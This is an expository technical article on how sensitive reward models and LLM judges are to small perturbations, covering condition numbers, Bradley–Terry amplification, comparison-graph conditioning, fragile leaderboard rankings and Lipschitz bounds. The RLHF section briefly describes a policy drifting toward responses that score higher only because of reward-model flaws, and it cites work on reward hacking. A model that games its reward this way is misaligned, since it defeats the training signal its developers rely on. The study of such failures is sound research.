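# Measuring how sensitive reward models and preference judges are to small perturbations

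## Reward models, judges and what it means for a score to be ill-conditioned

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to rate a response or pick the better of two. Here, "scorer" means either one. Developers use scorers in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive, to train language models, choose among their responses and rank models against each other. A score used for these purposes should not change when nothing of substance changes, for instance when someone rewords a response without altering its meaning. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics concerned with error in computation, has long had measures of this kind of sensitivity. Numerical analysts call a problem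 ill-conditioned when a negligible change in its data can change the answer materially.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Engineers take a pretrained transformer (the network architecture behind current language models), remove the last layer, which predicts the next word or piece of a word, and attach a layer with a single output. The transformer turns the prompt x and the response y into a vector φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of those entries:

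r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Training fits the weights η to human comparisons and usually adjusts the underlying transformer as well. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources.

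To get from such choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, and the difference inside it is the margin, m. A margin of zero means even odds. A margin of 0.2 gives A a probability of 0.55, and a margin of 2.0 gives it 0.88. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data, where y_w is the response that the annotator preferred and y_l the other one:

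loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.60 for a pair with margin 0.2 and 0.13 for a pair with margin 2.0. It rises to 2.13 if the model scores the wrong response higher by 2.0. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart. The loss does not limit how fast the margin changes as text departs from the training examples, so a reward model can fit its data very well and still be highly sensitive to small changes in those examples.

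An LLM judge needs no such training. Its user writes a prompt that contains the criteria, one or more responses, and a request for a verdict or a grade. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes judges as a cheap substitute for human annotation in large benchmarks and continuous monitoring. It lists prompt sensitivity and positional bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, among their systematic errors. A judge that answers "A" or "B" also has a kind of margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. A judge that writes a whole number from 1 to 10 can only change its grade in steps, so a small change in the prompt either leaves the grade unchanged or makes it jump. If the judge samples its answers, the grade may jump even when the prompt stays identical.

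### What people do with a score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model under training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without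 it, the policy may drift to responses that score higher because of flaws in the reward model but are no better.

A score can also improve responses without further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Finally, evaluators rank models by the average score of their responses, or by share of wins when a judge compares the responses in pairs.

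### Condition numbers, errors and Lipschitz constants

Let f be a function and x its input. The absolute condition number of f at x is the largest factor by which f can magnify a very small change in x. For a differentiable function with one output it equals the length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖. The relative condition number compares proportions instead. In *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham gives it as

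cond(f, x) = ‖x‖ · ‖J(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives. The two can lie far apart. For the natural logarithm at x = 1.01 the absolute condition number is 0.99 and the relative one is about 100: an increase of 1% in x, from 1.01 to 1.0201, doubles the logarithm from 0.00995 to 0.0199.

Both numbers depend on how one measures the size of a change. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) show this for parts of a transformer, including a layer that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. The layer's condition number never exceeds 2 if one measures each entry's change as a proportion of that entry, for both input and output. If one instead measures the input change relative to the largest entry, but still measures the output entry by entry, the condition number grows without limit as the smallest entry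 approaches zero. Calling a network ill-conditioned is therefore incomplete without specifying how changes are measured.

Condition numbers connect two kinds of error. The forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one. The backward error is the smallest change in the data that would make the computed answer exactly right. Suppose someone computes the square root of 2 as 1.4. The forward error is about 0.014, or 1%. Since 1.4 is the exact root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04, or 2%. The relative condition number of the square root is one half, and half of 2% is 1%. In *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), Higham gives the general rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. Similarly, a reward model may give a response the correct score for a very slightly different response. The backward error is then small,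 but the score can still be badly off if the condition number is large.

The term "ill-conditioned" does not transfer perfectly from numerical analysis, where conditioning is a property of the problem and a poor algorithm can give a bad answer even to a well-conditioned problem. No one has an exact formula for human preference, so we cannot analyze the "problem" that a scorer solves. We can examine the function that the trained network computes, and "ill-conditioned" is best taken as a description of that function.

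A condition number describes the effect of vanishingly small changes, while the Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of changes of any size. It is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖. The constant is global if the inequality has to hold for every pair of inputs, and local if it only has to hold for inputs near a given x. As that neighbourhood shrinks, the local constant approaches the absolute condition number at x. The sigmoid has a global Lipschitz constant of 0.25, its slope at zero, so a change of 0.4 in a Bradley–Terry margin can never move the predicted probability by more than 0.1. Close to z = 5, the sigmoid's local constant is only about 0.007.

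### Why the margin and not the score

The relative condition number of the score r does not show whether a reward model is ill-conditioned, because it depends on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary in a model trained on comparisons. Suppose a response has a score of 2 and a gradient of length 4, and the input vector has length 1. The relative condition number is then 4/2 = 2. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the gradient unchanged but raises the score to 102, so the relative condition number falls to about 0.04. By this measure the model has become about fifty times more stable, although no preference has changed. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so a common shift does not change the likelihood. It also does not change the best policy under the RLHF objective, the winner of best-of-n, or the order of a ranking.

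(Some reward models learn from numerical ratings by least squares, and there the ratings do fix a zero point. But a rating scale from 1 to 5 is no less arbitrary than one from 101 to 105.)

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the absolute condition number unchanged, but changing the unit does not. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the gradient ten times as long, even though every response keeps its rank. The sign of the margin decides a preference, so the quantities to study are the margin and how fast it changes.

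### The distance to a flip

Let z stand for the vector that a perturbation changes, for example the numerical representation of both responses together, and let m(z) be the margin. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

m(z + δ) ≈ m(z) + ∇m(z) · δ

The preference flips when the right-hand side reaches zero, which requires ∇m · δ = −m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product ∇m · δ can be no larger in size than ‖∇m‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ lies along the gradient. The smallest perturbation that reverses the preference therefore has length

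d = |m| / ‖∇m‖

This formula for the distance to a flip comes from work on image classifiers. *DeepFool* (2015) starts from the linear case, in which d is exactly the distance from a point to the plane that separates the two classes. For curved boundaries, the method recomputes the linear approximation after every step until the decision changes.

Consider two pairs of responses, each with a margin whose gradient has length 4. In the first pair the margin is 0.2, so the preference flips at distance 0.2/4 = 0.05. In the second the margin is 2.0, so the preference flips at 0.5. The margin's absolute condition number is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second preference takes a perturbation ten times larger to flip. The margin alone isn't enough either, since a pair with margin 2.0 and a gradient of length 40 also flips at 0.05. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks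 with built-in robustness guarantees, similarly notes that a standard classifier may have a large margin at a point and lose it within a very short distance.

Unlike either condition number of the score, the ratio is unaffected by both shifting and rescaling the rewards. A constant added to all rewards cancels in the margin, and multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 10. The ratio is also closely related to a standard quantity in numerical analysis, since the relative condition number of the margin is ‖z‖ · ‖∇m‖/|m|, or ‖z‖/d. *What Is a Condition Number?* notes that for matrix inverses, eigenvalues and roots of polynomials, the condition number is the reciprocal of the relative distance to the nearest problem whose condition number is infinite. For a preference, the nearest such problem is a tie.

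As a first-order estimate, d carries no guarantee, because the gradient may grow away from the point where it was measured. Replacing that gradient with a Lipschitz constant that holds throughout the neighbourhood gives a guarantee. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) shows that a classifier with Lipschitz constant L keeps its prediction as long as the margin is at least √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The factor √2 appears because the difference between two outputs can change up to √2 times as fast as the output vector as a whole. The argument for a pair of responses is simpler. If the reward has Lipschitz constant 4 and each response moves by at most ε, each score moves by at most 4ε and the margin by at most 8ε, so a margin of 2.0 is safe for any ε below 0.25. It is hard to find a value of L for a whole transformer that is small enough to be useful.

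Another limitation of both the guarantee and the estimate is that they concern only the worst direction. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) considers the worst case too pessimistic for language models and defines an absolute directional condition number, the length of J(x)v for one chosen direction v. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of a random vector along the gradient is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length. The pair with margin 0.2, which flips under a perturbation of 0.05 in the worst direction, would then need a random perturbation of about 3.2, and would flip only if that perturbation reduced the margin. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary rewording behaves more like a random perturbation or more like the worst one.

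For very small perturbations, the derivative stops being a reliable guide because computers round numbers. Islam and colleagues moved an input embedding across a grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, close to a point where a language model's two leading next tokens were almost tied. The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring grid points. Elsewhere, most tiny steps changed nothing and a few caused jumps. They tested next-token prediction, not scorers, but a scorer's margin would presumably be just as erratic if it were no larger than rounding error, whatever its gradient.

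### Stability and response

A more serious difficulty with distance is that two texts with the same meaning need not lie close together inside a network. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used the same first-order expansion to bound how far the log probability of a language model's next token can differ between two prompts. The bound is the length of the gradient times the distance between the prompts' internal representations. They then measured both factors for twelve question templates with the same meaning. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, on a set of multiple-choice science questions, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to bring the bound near zero. A paraphrase can therefore move a text a long way in the space where the derivative is taken. Changing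 "5 mg" to "50 mg" in medical advice adds a single character and may move the text much less.

For text, then, "small" has to refer to meaning, and a good scorer has to satisfy two demands. Its preferences should hold when meaning is preserved and respond when meaning changes. A scorer that returns 5 for every text has a condition number of zero but is useless. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) calls the first property robustness and the second sensitivity. It also gives a reason to test rankings rather than raw scores. Putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a somewhat lower score. If both responses are put in quotation marks, their order should stay the same, because the style change applies to both.

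*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) makes a similar division for LLM judges. It replaces the usual single accuracy figure with eight. Four measure whether a judge detects differences in content, such as factual errors or omissions, three measure whether its judgments stay stable when style, length or position changes, and one measures the quality of its explanations. Two judges with nearly equal overall accuracy can fail for quite different reasons.

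Too little sensitivity also harms training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model's scores vary little across a policy's responses, the objective is flat and learning is slow, however accurate the model is. A reward model could in principle give different responses widely varying scores and still be insensitive to rewording. Ideally, its gradient would be small along changes that preserve meaning and large along changes that alter it. A global Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between these directions, so lowering it reduces both gradients and may shrink the margins too. For this reason, *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a network with a small constant, trained without regard to its margins, gives guarantees that are correct but close to zero.

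### Four things that can change

So far z has stood for the text, but researchers also perturb other things, and each has its own literature and vocabulary. Wu and colleagues change the input text in 28 ways, from adding spaces around punctuation to paraphrasing it fully, and use the terms "robustness" and "brittleness".

Researchers can test a judge by changing its instructions while keeping the responses fixed. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) varies the rubric order, the grade labels and the reference answer, and calls the resulting shifts scoring bias. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varies only the numerical scale used by seventeen judges. Changing the scale affected the evaluations, though stronger and larger judges were generally more stable, and explicitly stating the maximum score reduced the instability.

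A third option is to change the preference data from which a reward model learns. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats the probability of one preference as a function of the probabilities of others, and calls that probability M-sensitive wherever its partial derivative exceeds M in absolute value. The absolute value of that derivative is the absolute condition number for a single input. Finally, one can perturb the scorer's own parameters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) does this and derives a radius of the same form as |m|/‖∇m‖, with a response's score relative to the group average in place of the margin.

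"Ill-conditioned" is thus a borrowed term here, not an established one for reward models or judges. Where condition numbers appear in work on language models, as in Budzinskiy and colleagues and Islam and colleagues, they describe how rounding errors affect transformers in general. The theory of ranking from comparisons uses "condition number" in a different sense. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) uses it for the ratio of the largest to the smallest item score under the Bradley–Terry model, after exponentiation. If rewards run from 0 to 3, that ratio is about 20. It measures how widely the items are spread, not how much an answer changes when the data change.

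Findings about one kind of perturbation cannot be assumed to hold for another, as the linear layer at the top of a reward model shows. Suppose the representation has two entries, the weights are η = (4, 0), and the representations of the two responses differ by (0.05, 2) in one pair and by (0.05, 0) in another. Both pairs have a margin of 0.2. If we perturb the representation of a single response, the gradient of the margin is η, which has length 4, so both preferences flip at a distance of 0.05. If we perturb the weights instead, the gradient is the difference between the two representations. The first preference then flips at a distance of about 0.1, and the second only at 4, the length of the whole weight vector. Someone who tested only changes to the text would find the two pairs equally fragile.

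## How Bradley–Terry models amplify small changes in preference data

Preference data always contain some noise. Annotators misread a response or click the wrong button, and a different group would have voted slightly differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small change in the data for one pair also affects predictions for other pairs, because each response has a single score that is used in every comparison. If people prefer A to B slightly less often, the predicted probability that they prefer A to C changes too, even if nobody compared A with C.

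### Log-odds add

Xu and Kankanhalli ask how large that movement can be. In their general model, the probability p_ij of preferring option i to option j is a function g of the score difference s_i − s_j. They assume that g is strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, that g(x) tends to 0 as x → −∞ and to 1 as x → ∞, and that g(x) + g(−x) = 1. With a third option k, s_i − s_j is the sum of s_i − s_k and s_k − s_j, so any two of p_ij, p_ik and p_kj determine the third.

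In the Bradley–Terry model g is the sigmoid. Its inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives

log[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = log[p_ik/(1 − p_ik)] + log[p_kj/(1 − p_kj)]

Now hold p_kj fixed and differentiate both sides with respect to p_ik. The derivative of the log-odds is 1/[p(1 − p)], and therefore

∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [p_ik(1 − p_ik)]

The numerator is at most 0.25, which it reaches at even odds. The denominator goes to zero as p_ik approaches 0 or 1, so the ratio is large when people almost always prefer i to k but the model gives i and j similar scores.

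Suppose p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02. The odds are 99 to 1 for i over k and 1 to 49 for k over j. The odds for i over j are their product, 99/49 or about 2.02, so p_ij ≈ 0.67. If p_ik drops to 0.98, the first odds become 49 to 1, the product is exactly 1 and p_ij = 0.50, so a change of one percentage point eliminates a two-to-one preference. The derivative at the starting point is about 22, but it shrinks as p_ik falls, so p_ij loses 17 points rather than 22. Xu and Kankanhalli use a version of this example in which p_ik moves to 0.9999 and to 0.9801. Their formula then gives 0.995 and 0.50 for p_ij, although they print 0.96 for the first.

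They also work out exactly when the derivative exceeds a given M greater than 1. This can only happen if p_kj lies below 1/(1 + M) or above M/(1 + M), with p_ik close enough to the opposite extreme. As p_ik tends to 1, the derivative tends to (1 − p_kj)/p_kj. For p_kj = 0.02 this limit is 49, and the derivative passes 20 once p_ik is above 0.988. When two strong preferences point the same way, the derivative is small. With p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.98, it is only about 0.02. Strong preferences therefore make a Bradley–Terry model sensitive only when they point in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

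For the general model, Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the derivative can be arbitrarily large. The proof requires the slope of g to approach zero at both extremes. Their assumptions do not quite guarantee this, but it holds for the Bradley–Terry model and for Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution function instead of the sigmoid.

If all combinations of p_ik and p_kj were equally likely, the derivative would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%, but real models do not produce all combinations equally often. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 pairs of responses from a dialogue dataset released by Anthropic. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the response that annotators had chosen in 21% of the pairs. A much smaller model from the OpenAssistant project did so in 2%. The share of near-certain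 preferences therefore depends heavily on the spread of a model's scores, as well as on the data.

### Small in probability or small in score

Whether a factor of 22 is a defect is debatable. In log-odds, the margin between i and j is the sum of the other two margins, so its derivative with respect to either one is 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.98 changes a margin by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by 0.04. The Bradley–Terry model therefore amplifies errors that are small in probability, but not a reward model's errors if they are about equally large in score everywhere. Votes produce errors that are small in probability, because when 100 people compare i with k, one changed vote can move the result from 0.99 to 0.98.

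An example with the Nemotron model shows why it matters whether a change is measured in probability or in score. A user asks about poisons, and one response is "Why do you want to know this?" Xu and Kankanhalli added a second sentence in which the assistant says it is unsure about wanting to tell. The response's probability of beating a long, harmful answer fell only from 0.9993 to 0.9820, but its probability of beating a short, vague and still harmful answer fell from 0.95 to 0.44, which reversed the preference. The added sentence lowered the response's score by about 3.3, enough to reverse any preference for that response with a smaller margin. Xu and Kankanhalli present the reversal as a consequence of strong preferences, but the weak point is how the reward model's score reacts to a change in the text. The Bradley–Terry formula only makes the drop look small in one comparison and large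 in the other.

### Training on extreme preferences, and ranking more than two options

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether language models trained on such preferences behave as the formula predicts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their synthetic data asked which of two animals the model prefers, choosing from dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 percentage points. No sample compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset and asked each trained model every question 200 times.

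The learned preference between the first and third animals swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A second model, Zephyr-7B, showed similar shifts. When the first animal beat the second in only half of the samples, the unseen preference changed roughly in proportion to the data, as predicted. However, some of the large shifts occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect existing biases in the language models or difficulties in optimization. The grid was also too coarse to test the formula closely. When the first animal beats the second with probability 0.99, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the unseen probability rises from 0 to 0.84 within the first step of 0.05, so the experiment has hardly any points where the predicted change is steepest. The results are therefore better evidence that extreme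 preferences can make unseen ones jump than they are for the formula itself.

The analysis extends to the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a probability to a whole ranking of K options. It builds the ranking from the top, choosing each option from those that remain with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. For larger K, Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that the region in which the probability of one ranking is M-sensitive to that of another has an area of β²/(6αM²), where α > 1 and β < 1 both depend on the score differences. This area is always smaller than in the pairwise case; for M = 10, it is below 0.0017, compared with 0.0032 for pairs. They conclude that collecting longer rankings may make preference models more robust, at a higher cost.

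That conclusion needs some care because a ranking of three options is one of six possible rankings, so its probability is usually smaller than that of a pairwise preference and can change less. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that i ranks above j is still the sigmoid of s_i − s_j, so for the same scores, any pairwise preference is exactly as sensitive as under Bradley–Terry. Longer rankings could still help by providing more information about the scores, but the comparison of areas does not measure that.

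### How the comparison graph determines the scores

The calculation so far took the probabilities as known. In practice people estimate the scores from votes, and the factor p(1 − p) turns up again. Suppose each of n items has its own free score and annotators compare items i and j a total of m_ij times. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss summed over all votes. The second derivatives of that sum form a matrix, the Hessian, with entries

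H_ij = −m_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij) for i ≠ j, and H_ii = Σ_j m_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij)

The matrix H is a graph Laplacian. The graph's nodes are the items, and an edge of weight m_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij) joins each compared pair. To first order, a small change in the votes moves the scores by the inverse of H times that change, ignoring a common shift of all scores, which has no effect. If H has a very small eigenvalue besides the zero eigenvalue for this shift, the problem is ill-conditioned, and a few votes can change some combination of scores by a large amount. An edge can have a low weight because few people compared the two items or because nearly everyone agreed about them.

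Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network whose edge weights are conductances. The effective resistance between two items is the voltage difference between them when one unit of current enters at one and leaves at the other. Han, Luo and Xu prove that, if the graph is well enough connected, the estimated margin between the items is approximately normal around the true margin, with variance equal to this resistance.

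Suppose 100 people compare i with k and another 100 compare k with j, with the probabilities 0.99 and 0.02 from before. The conductances are 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99 and 100 × 0.0196 = 1.96, so the resistances are 1.01 and 0.51, which add in series to 1.52. The estimated margin between i and j therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.2, while the true margin is 0.70, so 200 votes leave even its sign in doubt. If k were evenly matched with both, the same number of votes would give a standard deviation of 0.28. A direct comparison of i with j has a conductance of 0.22, so three of them give about as much information about the margin as all 200 votes involving k.

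In the extreme case, no finite scores fit the data. Han and colleagues restate Ford's 1957 theorem that scores are finite and unique only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If i had won all 100 of its comparisons with k and had no others, i's estimated score would be infinite.

For large graphs Han and colleagues bound the error of all margins at once. If R_ij is the effective resistance and λ₂ the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, known as the spectral gap, the error is at most of the order of

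√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

with constants that grow with the range of the true scores. The first term belongs to the particular pair and the second to the graph as a whole. The bound requires the score range to stay limited and the spectral gap to grow faster than (log n)². If the scores span a range κ, the weight of a single vote can be as low as 1/(4e^κ) instead of 1/4, which is how near-certain preferences enter.

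The shape of the comparison graph matters even if all preferences are moderate. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied which pairs to compare, given a fixed number N of comparisons among d items. The total squared error of the scores is of the order of d²/N if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, and also in a star, where every item is compared with one common opponent. In a path, where each item is compared only with its neighbours, the worst-case error is at least of the order of d³/N. The same holds for a barbell, in which two fully compared groups are joined by a single link. With 100 items, the path and the barbell therefore need roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, up to constant factors. Shah and colleagues also show that the worst-case error grows without limit if the scores may be arbitrarily far apart.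 The result for the star therefore assumes that the common opponent is not far better or worse than the rest, unlike k in the example.

But bounds based on the spectral gap can be too crude. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) points out that they miss the correct error rates on general graphs and that effective resistance is the relevant quantity. They may also treat the performance gap and the graph's connectivity as separate factors, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) observes of one such bound, whereas the weighted Laplacian combines them. A lopsided comparison that is the only link between items does a great deal of harm, but the harm is small if many other paths connect them.

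### Dropping a handful of votes

This theory applies most directly to public leaderboards, because each language model on them has one free score. On Chatbot Arena, the best known leaderboard, users write a prompt, read two models' responses, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader.

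With tens of thousands of votes, there are too many subsets to test them all. Huang and colleagues instead give each vote a weight, 1 for keeping it and 0 for dropping it, and approximate the effect of changing the weights by a first-order expansion. This calculation inverts the same p(1 − p)-weighted matrix as above and estimates how much each vote affects the margin between two models. They then drop the votes whose removal should shrink that margin most and refit all scores exactly, so any change of leader they report is certain. The method can still miss changes, because several votes may matter together even if none looks influential alone. A check on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

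Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (about 0.003%) swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of these models had lost to a much weaker one, Vicuna-13B in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Huang and colleagues applied the same method to other platforms and, for comparison, to two sports, with the following results.

| Data | Judge | Comparisons dropped to change the leader | Share |
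|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | none | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | none | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

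Percentages make small datasets look more stable than they are. The 2.2% of tennis matches that had to be removed to overturn the ranking amounted to only six matches. MT-bench with human judges needed the most removals, both in number and as a percentage. Rankings from human votes were easier to overturn than rankings from LLM judges on Chatbot Arena but harder on MT-bench, so neither was consistently more fragile.

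Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of MT-bench to its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert annotators. Their other results suggest that large margins between models could explain it at least as well. When they removed every comparison involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader, and 63 more when they excluded the models in second to fifth place. The top of their basketball ranking is nearly as fragile as the top of Chatbot Arena's, although basketball results involve no careless annotators. MT-bench ranks only six models, and a ranking of six models with clear gaps between them would be hard to overturn whatever the quality of the questions. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

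The result on Chatbot Arena doesn't show much about how far the scores move. Suppose the votes on a leading model add up to a conductance of 1,000, as 5,000 votes with an average weight of 0.2 would. Deleting one surprising loss then raises the model's score by about 0.001. Two such deletions can reverse a margin of at most about 0.002, which corresponds to a win probability of 50.05%. The scores are well determined, but the order of the top two is close to a coin toss. This weakness differs from the one in the three-item example, where the votes barely determined the margin.

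Worst-case removal also disrupts rankings much more than ordinary sampling noise does. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, the leader on Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader on every other dataset stayed the same in all 100. Accounting for uncertainty helps only a little. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap, and removing 29 votes changed which models were in first place.

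### What carries over to reward models

A reward model is trained with the same loss but on much sparser comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons and the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. If each response had its own freely fitted score, every winner would end up infinitely far above its loser, and scores from different pairs could not be compared.

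Training works nonetheless because the responses share parameters. Take the simplest case, a weighted sum η · φ(x, y) of fixed features. For a training pair, let Δφ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. The Hessian with respect to the weights is then

H = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

summed over the pairs. The factor p(1 − p) is still there, but feature differences have taken the place of the graph. The model now determines poorly those directions in which the training pairs rarely differ. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ by one unit in a first feature only, 10 pairs differ by one unit in a second feature only, and p(1 − p) is 0.2 throughout. The estimated weight of the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.07 and that of the second 0.71. A new pair of responses that differ in the second feature gets an unreliable margin, no matter how many comparisons the dataset holds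 in total.

Log-odds still add when a neural network produces the scores, because each response still has one score. But we can no longer assume that p_kj stays fixed when p_ik changes. If annotators change their labels for i and k, retraining adjusts shared weights, which may change the scores of i, j and k, along with those of responses to quite different prompts. Depending on the features, p_ij may change by more or less than the closed formula predicts, or in the opposite direction. Thousands of similar pairs can outweigh one wrong label, but a systematic error in labelling one type of response can spread to every response with similar features. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that real language models only approximately follow the preference models in their analysis, and that human preferences may not be consistent enough for any such model to fit.

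Near-certain preferences are still a problem. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for a neural network that maps fixed embeddings to scores, under smoothness assumptions on the true reward. Their bound on the error of a margin contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. They conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. However, people label close pairs less accurately. In a simple model with normally distributed rewards, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators order 67% of pairs correctly, and 84% when the variance of the rewards is ten times as large.

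They also argue that a reward model used to pick the best response needs only the right order, not the right probabilities. An error that changes a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.98 doesn't change the order of that pair. The error can matter when the same scores are used to decide a closer comparison, or when a training algorithm uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

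## Bounding and estimating the Lipschitz constant of a transformer that gives scores

How far a score moves when someone edits the text depends on the transformer that computes it. The transformer's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, would bound that movement, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, which are simpler than transformers. This means that no known method stays fast as the network grows.

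Researchers look for bounds or estimates instead. An upper bound guarantees that a preference holds within some distance of the input. A lower bound shows only that the model is at least that sensitive. For example, if the scores of two inputs differ by 4 times the distance between them, the true constant is at least 4 but may be much larger, so a preference may flip at a smaller distance than a constant of 4 would suggest.

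### Multiplying layer by layer

A transformer is a chain of simple operations, most of which have known Lipschitz constants. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, so the spectral norm is its Lipschitz constant. Common non-linear functions, such as the sigmoid and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), have constants of at most 1. Constants multiply when one operation feeds into another, and add when the network adds the outputs of two operations. Combining constants this way always gives an upper bound, which for a fully connected network is the product of the spectral norms of all its matrices.

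Multiplying the layers' spectral norms can give a very loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose two layers act on vectors with two entries. The first multiplies the first entry by 10 and the second entry by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Six such pairs in a row have a bound of 10¹² and still a true constant of 1. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rare. Bounds on sums can be loose for a similar reason. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a constant of 1, which gives a bound of 2 for their sum, but the sum is |x|, whose constant is 1.

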